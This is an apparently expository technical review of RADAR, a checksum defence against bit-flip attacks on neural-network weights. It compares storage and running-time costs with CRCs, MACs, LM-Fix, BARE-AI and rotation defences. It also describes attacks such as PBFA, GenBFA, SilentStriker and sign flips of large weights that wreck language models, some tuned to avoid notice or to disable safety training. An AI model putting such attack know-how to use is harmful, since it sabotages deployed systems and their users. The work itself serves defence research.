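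A flatter model can also use larger groups with nearly the same recovered accuracy. Pranto and colleagues write that ResNet-20 tolerated groups four times as large, but their table shows an eightfold increase, from 8 to 64, with a recovered accuracy of 80.93% instead of 81.13%. For ResNet-18 the group size doubled, from 512 to 1,024, and recovered accuracy fell from 60.18% to 59.47%. A factor of two is the safer figure for a network of that size. Training the flatter models took about ten times as long as usual on CIFAR-10, but only 1.18 times as long on ImageNet when the penalty was applied only to the last layers.

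For their ImageNet models, Pranto and colleagues say they fine-tuned only the final layer, which they consider the most sensitive. If these models include the ResNet-18 in the RADAR test, changing the final layer alone halved the loss. That would be surprising if nearly all the loss came from zeroed weights in the early layers. However, a less sensitive final layer might absorb errors from earlier layers, and the doubts about the attack make this weak evidence either way.

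## Storage, running time and the choice of group size

Doubling the group size halves the number of signatures. How much that saves depends on how much room the signatures take to begin with.

### Two bits per group

Two bits for every $G$ weights come to $2/G$ bits per weight. Since each weight takes eight bits, the signatures enlarge the model by a fraction

$$\frac{2/G}{8} = \frac{1}{4G},$$

which is 3.1% at $G = 8$ and 0.05% at $G = 512$.

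ResNet-18 has 11,678,912 weights, not counting biases and normalization. Li and colleagues pad the last group of any layer whose size is not a multiple of $G$, which at $G = 512$ applies only to the first layer. The model then has 22,811 groups and 45,622 signature bits, or 5.57 KB at 1,024 bytes to the KB, against 5.6 KB in the paper. ResNet-20 has 268,336 weights, which make 33,542 groups of eight and need 8.19 KB, against 8.2 KB in the paper. The smaller model needs more storage because its groups are 64 times smaller.

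The secrets add almost nothing. A 16-bit key and a stride for each of ResNet-18's 21 layers fit in about 100 bytes.

### Running time in simulation

Li and colleagues timed RADAR in gem5, a hardware simulator. They simulated eight Arm Cortex-M4F microcontroller cores running at 1 GHz, with the two small caches described earlier. The simulated machine classified one image at a time.

| Model | Without RADAR | RADAR, no interleaving | RADAR with interleaving |
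|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, $G = 8$ | 66.3 ms | 68.7 ms (+3.56%) | 69.8 ms (+5.27%) |
| ResNet-18, $G = 512$ | 3,268 ms | 3,287 ms (+0.58%) | 3,328 ms (+1.83%) |

The full scheme adds 1.83% to the running time of ResNet-18, consistent with the "<2%" in the paper's conclusion. The abstract's figure of below 1% holds only for ResNet-18 without interleaving, but the reported detection rate of 96.1% and recovered accuracy above 60% both depend on interleaving.

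The check adds little running time on these models because a convolutional layer uses each weight at many positions in the image. ResNet-18 does about 1.8 billion multiplications per image, or roughly 155 per weight, while the check adds each weight once. One addition per 155 multiplications is about 0.6%, close to the simulated 0.58%.

ResNet-20 reuses its weights about as often as ResNet-18, yet its overhead without interleaving is six times as high. The likely cause is the work at the end of each group, where the program truncates the sum and compares two signatures. If the time per weight and the time per group are the same in both models, both can be calculated from the timings. They come to about 1.5 nanoseconds per weight and 60 per group without interleaving, and about 5 and 64 with it. These estimates are rough because every layer of ResNet-20 fits in the second-level cache, while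 most of ResNet-18's layers do not. Still, the time per group barely changes, as expected if interleaving affects only how the processor reads the weights.

Reading in a scattered order is slow because a processor fetches memory in blocks, usually of 64 bytes. A group of 512 neighbouring weights fills eight blocks. When the members lie about 512 places apart, each one is in a different block, so adding up one group loads 32 KB, the whole first-level cache, to use 512 bytes. The pseudocode in the RADAR paper rearranges the weights into group order before adding them, which requires an extra copy.

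Much of this overhead looks avoidable. With a fixed stride of 515, for example, 515 consecutive weights belong to 515 different groups and have the same position within their groups, so they all have the same secret sign. A program could therefore read the weights in order and add or subtract them, 515 at a time, into 515 running totals that take about 1 KB. The order of the memory reads would no longer reveal the stride. Li and colleagues do not describe such a version, and it would not work with a secret reordering of the whole layer, where neighbouring weights have unrelated groups and signs.

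Larger batches also reduce the relative overhead, because the program checks the weights once per load, however many images then use them. If it runs eight images through each layer before loading the next, the same 60 ms of checking is spread over eight times the work, and the overhead falls from 1.83% to about 0.23%. Li and colleagues expect this reduction but timed only single images.

### Cyclic redundancy checks and Hamming codes

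Li and colleagues compare RADAR with two standard codes. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats the data as a binary polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial and stores the remainder. A Hamming code stores several parity bits, each covering a different selection of the data. Such codes are usually measured by their Hamming distance, the smallest number of bit flips that turns one valid block into another. According to a technical report from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, this distance is of primary importance in many practical situations.

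The codes in the comparison have a distance of 3, so they detect any one or two flips in a group, in any bit position. Each bit must therefore have its own pattern of changes in the check bits, because if two bits shared a pattern, the changes from flipping both would cancel. With $r$ check bits there are $2^r - 1$ patterns, which must cover both the data bits and the check bits. Eight weights hold 64 bits and need $r = 7$, while 512 weights hold 4,096 bits and need $r = 13$.

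| | Storage | Added time | Share of inference time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, $G = 8$, RADAR | 8.2 KB | 3.5 ms | 5.3% |
| ResNet-20, $G = 8$, CRC-7 | 28.7 KB | 17.9 ms | 27% |
| ResNet-18, $G = 512$, RADAR | 5.6 KB | 60 ms | 1.8% |
| ResNet-18, $G = 512$, CRC-13 | 36.4 KB | 317 ms | 9.7% |

A CRC over the MSBs alone needs ten bits per group on ResNet-18. This cuts the storage to 28.0 KB but saves only 2 ms, presumably because the program still has to read every weight. These times are for software on small cores, and a dedicated CRC circuit would be much faster.

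CRC-13 takes 6.5 times the storage of RADAR's signature, but it also catches the cancelling pairs and lone flips of bit 6 that the signature misses, which make up about 4% of PBFA's flips on ResNet-18. It is guaranteed to detect only up to two flips per group. An attacker who knows the polynomial can choose three flips that leave the remainder unchanged regardless of the weights, so a CRC needs secret grouping as much as a sum does.

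The extra bits could be more useful for repair. A code of distance 3 can correct one flip instead of detecting two, because the pattern in the check bits identifies the flipped bit. It would restore a damaged weight to its exact value and leave the other 511 in the group unchanged. However, it would mistake a pair of flips for a single flip somewhere else and might damage a third bit. Adding a 14th check bit lets the code repair single flips and still detect pairs, bringing storage to about 39 KB on ResNet-18. PBFA's flips on this model rarely share a group, so such a code should recover far more accuracy than zeroing does. Li and colleagues dismiss these codes because of the storage they need and do not test them for repair.

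### Choosing the group size

Storage is proportional to $1/G$, and the number of weights lost per flagged group is proportional to $G$. The chance that two random MSB flips in a layer of $W$ weights share a group and cancel is about $(G-1)/(2W)$, so it also rises almost in proportion to $G$. The last two columns of the table assume a layer of 100,000 weights. In a layer ten times as large, the risks in both columns would be ten times smaller.

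| $G$ | Added to an 8-bit model | ResNet-18 | 8 billion weights | Share of layer lost per flagged group | Two random MSB flips missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.1% | 356 KB | 250 MB | 0.008% | 1 in 29,000 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 178 KB | 125 MB | 0.016% | 1 in 13,000 |
| 32 | 0.78% | 89 KB | 63 MB | 0.032% | 1 in 6,500 |
| 64 | 0.39% | 45 KB | 31 MB | 0.064% | 1 in 3,200 |
| 128 | 0.20% | 22 KB | 16 MB | 0.13% | 1 in 1,600 |
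| 256 | 0.10% | 11 KB | 7.8 MB | 0.26% | 1 in 780 |
| 512 | 0.05% | 5.6 KB | 3.9 MB | 0.51% | 1 in 390 |
| 1,024 | 0.02% | 2.8 KB | 2.0 MB | 1.0% | 1 in 200 |

PBFA's flips cluster, so its pairs will cancel more often than the last column suggests.

Li and colleagues plotted recovered accuracy against storage and picked $G = 8$ for ResNet-20 and $G = 512$ for ResNet-18. These choices suit a machine with a 64 KB second-level cache. With more room, $G = 512$ is hard to justify for ResNet-18, because groups of 128 weights take only 17 KB more and recover accuracy to 66% after ten flips instead of 61%. At the estimated 64 nanoseconds per group, the smaller groups would add only about 0.1% to the running time. The work per group exceeds the work per weight only when groups have about a dozen weights or fewer.

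Using smaller groups in the small layers, as suggested earlier to limit the damage from zeroing, need not increase total storage. If every layer has about 1,000 groups, ResNet-18 needs about 5.1 KB, slightly less than at $G = 512$, and zeroing a flagged group never removes more than about 0.1% of its layer. The first layer then has groups of nine or ten weights, and the largest layers have groups of about 2,400.

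### Signatures for eight billion weights

For a language model with 8 billion 8-bit weights, which take 8 GB, the signatures take 3.9 MB at $G = 512$ and 31 MB at $G = 64$. Conventional error correction needs far more storage. Rahaman and colleagues put its parity bits at 1.22 MB for ResNet-18, about 11% of the model, and at that rate the 8 GB model would need about 0.9 GB.

The signatures have to fit in on-chip SRAM. *Bit-Flip Attack Resilience in AI Hardware through Built-in Performance Monitors* (*BARE-AI*, 2026) explains that Rowhammer cannot reach this memory because it uses a different kind of cell from DRAM, and ordinary programs cannot address it or activate its rows. The *BARE-AI* defence keeps only a few kilobytes on the chip, and finding room for megabytes is harder.

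A large graphics card such as NVIDIA's H200, with about 50 MB of second-level cache, has room for the signatures, which would take 8% of that cache at $G = 512$ and over 60% at $G = 64$. But the signatures can be evicted to DRAM, as on an ordinary processor. Small accelerators may not have enough space for them. In one 2026 design for running language models on such chips, the largest on-chip table takes 44 KB, about a ninetieth of what RADAR would need at $G = 512$.

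The chip does not need all the signatures at once, however. An operator could leave them in DRAM and protect them with message authentication codes (MACs), short tags computed from the data and a secret key. Without the key, an attacker who changes a signature cannot produce the matching tag. One 16-byte tag for every 8 KB of signatures would add less than 8 KB, which could also stay in DRAM. The chip would hold only the key and the block of signatures in use, and the MACs would cover 3.9 MB of signatures instead of 8 GB. Li and colleagues do not consider this arrangement.

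MACs can also protect the weights directly. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the source of the accelerator design with the 44 KB table, uses one 16-byte tag for every 16 KB of 8-bit weights. The tags add 0.1% to the model's size, twice the storage RADAR needs at $G = 512$, and an attacker has about one chance in $2^{128}$ of forging one. A failed check doesn't show which of the 16,384 weights changed, though, so it makes more sense to reload them all than to set them to zero.

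### Costs on graphics cards and accelerators

Running time is the greater obstacle for language models. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) ran a software version of RADAR with $G = 512$ on an H200, processing eight texts at once. They timed the model reading a prompt of about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) and then generating one more token for each text. The added milliseconds in the table are calculated from their percentages.

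| Model | Reading the prompt | Added by RADAR | Generating one token | Added by RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 33 ms | 2.2% (0.7 ms) | 4.3 ms | −1.4% (none) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 202 ms | 3.4% (7 ms) | 13.9 ms | 31.9% (4 ms) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 912 ms | 4.4% (40 ms) | 35.7 ms | 123.0% (44 ms) |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1,525 ms | 4.9% (75 ms) | 55.4 ms | 130.8% (72 ms) |

For the two largest models, the check takes about the same time when reading the prompt as when generating a token, because it adds up the same weights. Reading the prompt uses each weight thousands of times per text, so the check adds relatively little time. Generating a token uses each weight once per text, so the check takes longer than the generation itself.

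Liu and Chen caution that their figures do not reproduce RADAR's published overheads, which come from a different machine and different models. Their version looks far from optimal, since it sums Qwen2.5-7B's weights at roughly 150 GB per second, about 3% of the H200's rated memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB per second. It also finishes summing the weights before the multiplication starts, which may leave the gap between check and use described earlier.

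Checking less often is the simplest remedy. At Liu and Chen's speeds, Qwen2.5-7B takes about 8 seconds to read a prompt and generate 200 tokens, so one check per response would add about 0.5%. DeepNcode's decoding adds 37.3% if it runs at every inference, so Velčický and colleagues suggest running it once per 1,000 inferences, because flipping several weights with Rowhammer takes much longer than a single inference. Less frequent checks let a flip affect outputs before it is detected, but an operator who checks the weights after generating each response and before sending it would catch a flip in time to discard the response.

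Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, use that schedule with a different kind of check. They argue that existing software defences take too much time and memory on language models because the models have so many weights. Liu and Chen's timings support this for RADAR's running time, but its memory grew by only 0.049%. LM-Fix passes a fixed test text through the model and compares the final layer's output with a stored reference of less than 1 KB. With a test text of 200 tokens and responses of up to 200 tokens, this added 1.0% to 7.7% to the running time on an NVIDIA A100, with 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Repairing the weights requires additional stored data equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory.

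A cryptographic hash of the whole model needs only 32 bytes of storage, but it can be slow in software. Wang and colleagues measured 206 ms for SHA-256, a standard hash, over the 24.3 MB of an 8-bit ResNet-50. At that speed, hashing 8 GB would take about a minute, which is acceptable when a model loads but not between responses.

Dedicated hardware can check the weights as they arrive, with no second pass over memory. Rahaman and colleagues' checker adds 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator and never stalls it. In Qi and colleagues' simulations of a 0.5-billion-weight model, SILK added 0.41% to the time for reading the weights, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional MAC arrangement. SILK's circuit is large for such a small chip, at about a quarter of the accelerator's area including buffers. SILK also depends on reading the weights in order, because each check builds on the data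 before it. Fetching a random 512-byte piece means transferring 8.7 times as many bytes, so this kind of check would work badly with a program that gathers each interleaved group separately.

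## Language models and other number formats

RADAR's signature works because flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight always changes the group sum by 128. Large language models often use 4-bit or 16-bit weights, so an operator has to work out again which bits of the sum to keep. The operator also has to reconsider the repair, because some attacks on these models change weights that the model needs to function.

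### Four-bit weights

A 4-bit two's complement integer has the value $-8b_3 + 4b_2 + 2b_1 + b_0$ and runs from −8 to 7. Flipping its MSB moves the weight, and therefore the group sum $M$, by 8. The two-bit signature becomes

$$\lfloor M/8 \rfloor \bmod 4 .$$

The signature depends only on the remainder of $M$ after division by 32, so a 5-bit adder is enough. MSB flips escape detection in the same cases as before. For integers of $n$ bits, the divisor is $2^{n-1}$.

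With 4-bit weights, the signature is more sensitive to the lower bits than with 8-bit weights, because only three bits lie below the most significant one. It detects half of all flips of bit 2, a quarter of flips of bit 1 and an eighth of flips of bit 0. On average, it detects 47% of random flips across all bit positions, compared with 25% for 8-bit weights, so random errors would make RADAR zero almost twice as many groups. The signatures also take up twice as much space relative to the model (0.10% at $G = 512$).

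*SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng et al., 2025) attacks 4-bit floating-point weights that the software decodes with a lookup table. In that table, 0000 stands for 0 and 1000 for −0, so flipping the top bit of a zero weight does nothing, but flipping the second-lowest bit gives 0010, which stands for 8. The signature above would always detect the harmless flip but would detect the harmful one only a quarter of the time. The sum of the stored codes modulo 3 would suit this format better, because it also fits in two bits and changes after any single flip. Two flips in one group would still go undetected about half the time.

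### Sixteen-bit floating-point weights

A 16-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit, an exponent that sets its scale, and a mantissa that holds its digits. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, and bfloat16 has 8 and 7. In both, bit 15 is the sign and bit 14 is the top bit of the exponent.

Any weight smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in bit 14. Flipping that bit multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$ in FP16 and by $2^{128}$ in bfloat16, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 or about $3 \times 10^{36}$. Flipping the sign bit only turns 0.01 into −0.01.

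A checksum can cover both bits if it ignores what the number means and reads the 16 stored bits as an ordinary integer. A sign flip then changes the group sum by $2^{15}$ and a flip of bit 14 changes it by $2^{14}$. The matching signature has three bits:

$$\lfloor M/2^{14} \rfloor \bmod 8 .$$

These are bits 14 to 16 of the sum, counting from 0, which are the bits in RADAR's optional three-bit signature moved up by eight positions. The signature always detects a lone flip of the sign bit or the top exponent bit, and detects a lone flip of a lower bit $b$ with probability $2^{\,b-14}$. At $G = 512$ it adds 0.04% to the model's size.

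The secret signs must apply to the integers, not to the weights. Negating a floating-point weight changes only its sign bit, so a flip of bit 14 would add $2^{14}$ to the sum whatever the secret sign, and the mask would not hide the change.

Some harmful flips occur in lower bits. For a weight of 0.01, the second-largest growth from a single flip is a factor of 16, caused by flipping bit 12 in FP16 or bit 9 in bfloat16. The signature detects the FP16 flip 25% of the time and the bfloat16 flip only 3% of the time. Keeping bits 12 to 16 of the sum would close this gap for FP16 but add two bits to each group's signature.

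### Why adding the values themselves needs a tolerance

If the weights are added as floating-point numbers, each addition rounds its result. In bfloat16, for example, 256 + 1 gives 256. The total therefore depends on the order of the additions, which can differ between machines or software versions, so a check that requires an exact match can raise false alarms. A check with a tolerance misses any change smaller than the tolerance.

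Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured how much such a check misses when it examines matrix products instead of stored weights. The check computes the row sums of a product in two ways, which would agree exactly without rounding, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a set tolerance. The classical tolerance is the number of terms in each sum multiplied by the format's relative rounding error, and it is valid only up to 0.01. For 4,096 terms, it is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but about 32 in bfloat16, where it is useless.

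Khosla instead ran 20,000 fault-free multiplications of random matrices on one NVIDIA Tesla T4 graphics card and set the tolerance so that about one multiplication in a million should raise a false alarm. He then flipped single bits in the product matrices. The last column of the table gives the average detection rate predicted by the formula above for the three-bit signature of stored weights. The two columns describe different faults, so they show only where each kind of check is weak.

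| Flipped bit of a bfloat16 number | Khosla's check, measured | Three-bit signature, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 78% | 100% |
| Upper four exponent bits | 83% | 47% |
| Lower four exponent bits | 69% | 3% |
| Upper four mantissa bits | 5% | 0.2% |
| Lowest three mantissa bits | 0% | 0.01% |

Khosla's check caught 76% of exponent flips, short of the 90% target he had set before collecting any data. It can't detect flips in the lowest mantissa bits because their effect is smaller than the rounding noise, and flipping four of them at once didn't help. The integer signature misses flips because it discards most of the sum. Keeping more bits would catch more flips, and keeping 16 would catch any single flip without a tolerance. Stored weights need no tolerance because they should never change, whereas a computed product legitimately varies in its last digits.

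Khosla also found a bug in his program that anyone building a tolerance check could repeat. Exponent flips sometimes produce a result that isn't a finite number, and the program then reported "no fault" when it compared that result with the threshold. This hid up to 14% of the detections in some tests.

### Sign flips of large weights

Flipping the MSB of an 8-bit integer weight always moves it by 128 steps, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing a large weight. In floating point, a sign flip moves a weight by twice its size, so large weights are the natural targets. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses this in an attack that flips the signs of the largest weights in the first ten layers, with at most one flip in each convolution filter. The attack needs no data or gradients, though a stronger version uses gradients from one run on random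 input.

With ten flips, 43 of 48 ImageNet classifiers lost more than 60% of their accuracy. Random sign flips did little in most of these models, even 100,000 at a time. The choice of layer also matters. In ShuffleNetV2, flipping the largest weight in the whole network cut accuracy by 0.13%, while flipping the largest in the first ten layers cut it by 93.9%.

This weakens the argument for zeroing. RADAR's repair works well against PBFA because most attacked weights were near zero to begin with. Galil and colleagues estimate the damage from changing a weight $w$ by $\Delta w$ as $\tfrac{1}{2}H(\Delta w)^2$, where $H$ is the curvature of the loss for that weight. A sign flip changes $w$ by $-2w$ and zeroing changes it by $-w$, so the estimates are

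$$\text{sign flip: } 2Hw^2, \qquad \text{zeroing: } \tfrac{1}{2}Hw^2 .$$

Zeroing the flipped weight leaves a quarter of the damage, not counting the effect of losing the other weights in its group. The formula is reliable only for small changes, so the true share could be quite different when a model collapses completely.

For 8-bit weights, zeroing a weight after an MSB flip leaves a share $(w/128)^2$ of the flip's squared error, where $w$ is the original weight in quantization steps. This is 0.2% for a weight of 5 but 61% for a weight of 100. A weight of 127 becomes −1 when its MSB flips, so it is already close to zero and zeroing it changes almost nothing. Galil and colleagues also report results on 8-bit models, where a single flip cut ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.4%. If that flip hit the MSB of a large weight in two's complement, RADAR would detect it but fail to repair it.

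An operator could keep exact copies of the most important weights on the chip. Galil and colleagues used the PBFA attack to test how much it helps to protect the weights that their method ranks highest. Protecting about 100 weights of ResNet-18 lowered the average accuracy loss from 89% to 59%, and protecting 100,000 removed it. They write that protecting 1% of the weights nullifies the attack on every model they tried, but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44%. For a language model with 8 billion 8-bit weights, copies of the top 0.001% and their positions would take roughly 400 KB, a tenth of the space that RADAR's signatures need at $G = 512$. Copies of the top 1% would take about 400 MB, far too much for on-chip memory.

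### Attacks on language models

Language models have billions of weights, but a few bit flips can still destroy their accuracy. Xu and colleagues cite GenBFA, an evolutionary search that lowered an 8-billion-weight Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to 0% with three flips. Galil and colleagues tested three models on 50 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows these results alongside those for SilentStriker, Xu and colleagues' own attack, which they tested on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

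| Attack | Model | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBFA | Llama-3-8B, 8-bit | 3 | 67% | 0% |
| Sign flips | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 2 | 78% | 0% |
| Sign flips | Qwen3-4B | 14 | 86% | 0% |
| Sign flips | Nemotron Nano 8B | 32 | 94% | 0% |
| SilentStriker | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8-bit | 50 | 65.7% | 7.6% |

A single flip of the top exponent bit reduced each of Galil and colleagues' three models to 0% accuracy. Qwen3-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. The two sign flips were in different experts, yet they ruined every answer. Galil and colleagues suggest that the damaged outputs spread to later tokens through attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones.

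Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, claim that flipping one bit in a language model stored in GGUF, a common file format, cut its accuracy from 73.5% to 0%, and that they could produce such a flip remotely in as little as 31.7 seconds. These claims need independent confirmation, and the paper's description of each test group as undergoing "500-bit flip units" is hard to reconcile with single flips. They also report that flips in the file's header and metadata reduced every accuracy score to zero. This may be their most useful result for a defender, since a checksum of the weights doesn't cover those parts.

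Liu and Chen flipped random bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of 3 in 10,000. Most of the 500 runs did little harm, but in 26 of them the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose above 100. In the cases they examined, one flip could reproduce the collapse, and the damaged weights were all multiplied by the same input, channel 706. Its values reached about 6, while those of the surrounding channels mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero. The error in a layer's output is the change in the weight multiplied by the input, so the same flip caused an error about 30 times as large there.

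This affects the choice of interleaving stride. Suppose a layer stores its weights one output at a time, with 4,096 weights per output. The weights that read the same input channel are then 4,096 places apart. A stride of 512 with $G = 512$ would put 64 of them in the same group, and several flips aimed at one sensitive channel could cancel in the checksum. Any odd stride avoids this, because no two weights of the same channel share a group.

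SilentStriker's damage is harder to notice. Ruined models usually produce gibberish or repeat themselves, as when Qwen3-30B repeatedly wrote "I am a student". Xu and colleagues search for flips that make the content words of the correct answer less likely while keeping perplexity low. After 50 flips, GPT-4o's rating of how natural the text looked fell only from 66.0 to 61.1 out of 100, while GenBFA's flips brought it to 0. An operator watching for nonsense would miss SilentStriker, but a checksum doesn't depend on how the output looks.

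### Detecting one flip and repairing it

A single MSB flip is the easiest attack for RADAR to detect, because it always changes the signature, whatever the group size. The same is true of a single flip in the sign or top exponent bits with the 16-bit signature. To hide the flip, an attacker has to make a second one in the same secret group before the next check.

Attacks that flip more bits are not much harder to detect in layers this big. SilentStriker flips only MSBs in 8-bit models, ten at a time within one weight matrix. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 32,768 groups of 512, so if ten flips landed at random, two would share a group about once in 700 attempts.

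The guarantee covers only the weights. Liu and Chen point out that quantized language models also store scale factors, each of which multiplies a whole set of weights, so one bit flip in a scale factor can change the value of every weight in the set. A checksum over the stored integers doesn't detect this error because the integers themselves don't change.

Whether zeroing repairs the damage depends on the original weight. In the failures that Liu and Chen traced, the harm came from a wrong value multiplied by a large input. If the original weight was small, setting it to zero removes almost all of the error, and losing the other 511 weights removes only 0.003% of a matrix of that size. However, the sign flips in Galil and colleagues' tests hit large weights that the model apparently relies on. Zeroing such a weight doesn't restore the right value, so the model will still fail if it can't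 work without that weight. Galil and colleagues' results don't settle how often this would happen, because they tested reversed weights, which do more harm than missing ones. For language models, reloading the flagged groups is therefore the safer repair, and zeroing is only a stopgap.

No one appears to have published a test of how many flips RADAR's signature catches in a large language model, or of how well such a model recovers after zeroing. Liu and Chen timed the check, but their timings don't measure detection or recovery. The most similar methods are the checkers of Rahaman and colleagues, whose experiments include language models.

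### LM-Fix

Tahmasivand and colleagues tested how well LM-Fix's fixed test text reveals damage by flipping 500,000 random bits, one at a time, in each of ten models. With a test text of 200 tokens, LM-Fix detected between 91.1% and 99.8% of the flips and added 1.0% to 7.7% to the running time. They give the detection rate as more than 94% in their abstract, but five of the ten models fall below that. The detection rate was highest for Phi 4 mini, the only model in 8-bit integers, with 1.4% extra running time.

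LM-Fix detected between 8% and 48% of flips with a one-token text and between 96.8% and 99.9% with 1,000 tokens, because a longer text gives more chances for a flip to show. Using 1,000 tokens added 3.5% to 28.9% to the running time, with the largest increase for the smallest model. The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits, and Tahmasivand and colleagues found that they had no meaningful effect on perplexity. LM-Fix also detected every simulated attack that used 5 to 25 flips to disable a model's safety training, but the researchers tested the two attack methods on only one model.

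RADAR's two-bit signature would detect only about a quarter of random flips in 8-bit weights. LM-Fix also covers biases, normalization weights and errors in the cache, because all of these affect the output. However, it can miss errors in any part of the model that the test text doesn't use. In a mixture-of-experts model, a short text may never reach some experts. Nor does the text use the stored vectors for words it doesn't contain, unless the model also uses those vectors to produce its output. None of the ten models tested was a mixture of experts. A checksum of the weights avoids this problem because it checks each expert whenever the computer loads it.

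The repair restores the original values, which zeroing can't do. LM-Fix first clears the cache and tests again, in case the error was only in the cache. It then compares the output of every layer with a reference to find the damaged ones. In each damaged layer, it finds the affected columns of the weight matrix, rotates the matrix 90 degrees to find the affected rows, and solves linear equations for the weights where they cross. It reads the stored bits as integers for this step, as the 16-bit signature does, because rounding would prevent an exact answer. The stored data allows it to recover up to 50 weights per layer, and Tahmasivand and colleagues report that the repair is more than 100 times as fast as reloading the model. They suggest running a lightweight checksum on the early layers first and the full test only after a mismatch.

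### BARE-AI

*BARE-AI* (October 2026) monitors each layer's outputs for signs of an attack. Counters in the accelerator record statistics such as the share of near-zero values and the spread of the distribution. A small classifier, trained on clean and attacked runs, then classifies whether these statistics resemble an attack.

Its detection rate was up to 98% on image models and 74% to 95% on language models, the largest of which has about a billion weights. It detected 95% to 98% of exponent flips, 90% to 93% of sign flips and 70% to 75% of mantissa flips. Unlike a checksum, it raises false alarms. In a test with single random flips in an image model, it caught 91.3% of the flips and had a false-alarm rate of 4.2%, a rate that would be a serious nuisance for a service that checks every response.

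The hardware adds less than 3% to energy use, less than 4% to chip area and about 10% to running time, or about 6% with fewer counters. These figures are based on four image models and on scaled estimates of the accelerator's size. They are for a compact network on the chip, but the detection rates come from a larger combination of three classifiers running in software, so it is uncertain how well the compact network detects attacks.

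*BARE-AI*'s repair method hints at how zeroing might perform on language models. In suspect layers, it resets every weight far from the layer's average to that average, which is usually close to zero. After 15 bit flips, this raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.1% to 67.4%. After 100 flips, it raised Llama-3.2-1B's only from 22% to 27%, compared with 67.3% before the attack, and Qwen3-0.6B's from 15% to 28%. *BARE-AI* attributes the weak recovery on language models to errors that build up over their many layers and to the loss of the exact weight values.

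The filter may be part of the problem, because flipping a weight's sign doesn't change its magnitude. Any threshold that resets the flipped weight therefore also resets intact weights of the same magnitude. RADAR's signature would at least limit the loss of intact weights to the groups that changed.

### Spreading out the sensitive inputs

Liu and Chen's own defence, Rotated Robustness, uses rotations instead of a checksum. It multiplies a layer's inputs by a rotation matrix and the weights by the reverse rotation, which leaves the layer's result the same apart from rounding. The rotation spreads each unusually large input over many channels, so no single weight multiplies all of it. An attacker who knew the defence needed thousands of bit changes to reproduce failures that a single bit change had caused without it.

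On an H200 graphics card, the rotation increased the time to read a prompt by 5.2% to 14.1% and the time to generate a token by 0.5% to 9.8%. The paper's software version of RADAR more than doubled the generation time of the two largest models. But the rotation gives the operator no warning of an ongoing attack, and it leaves the flipped bits in memory.
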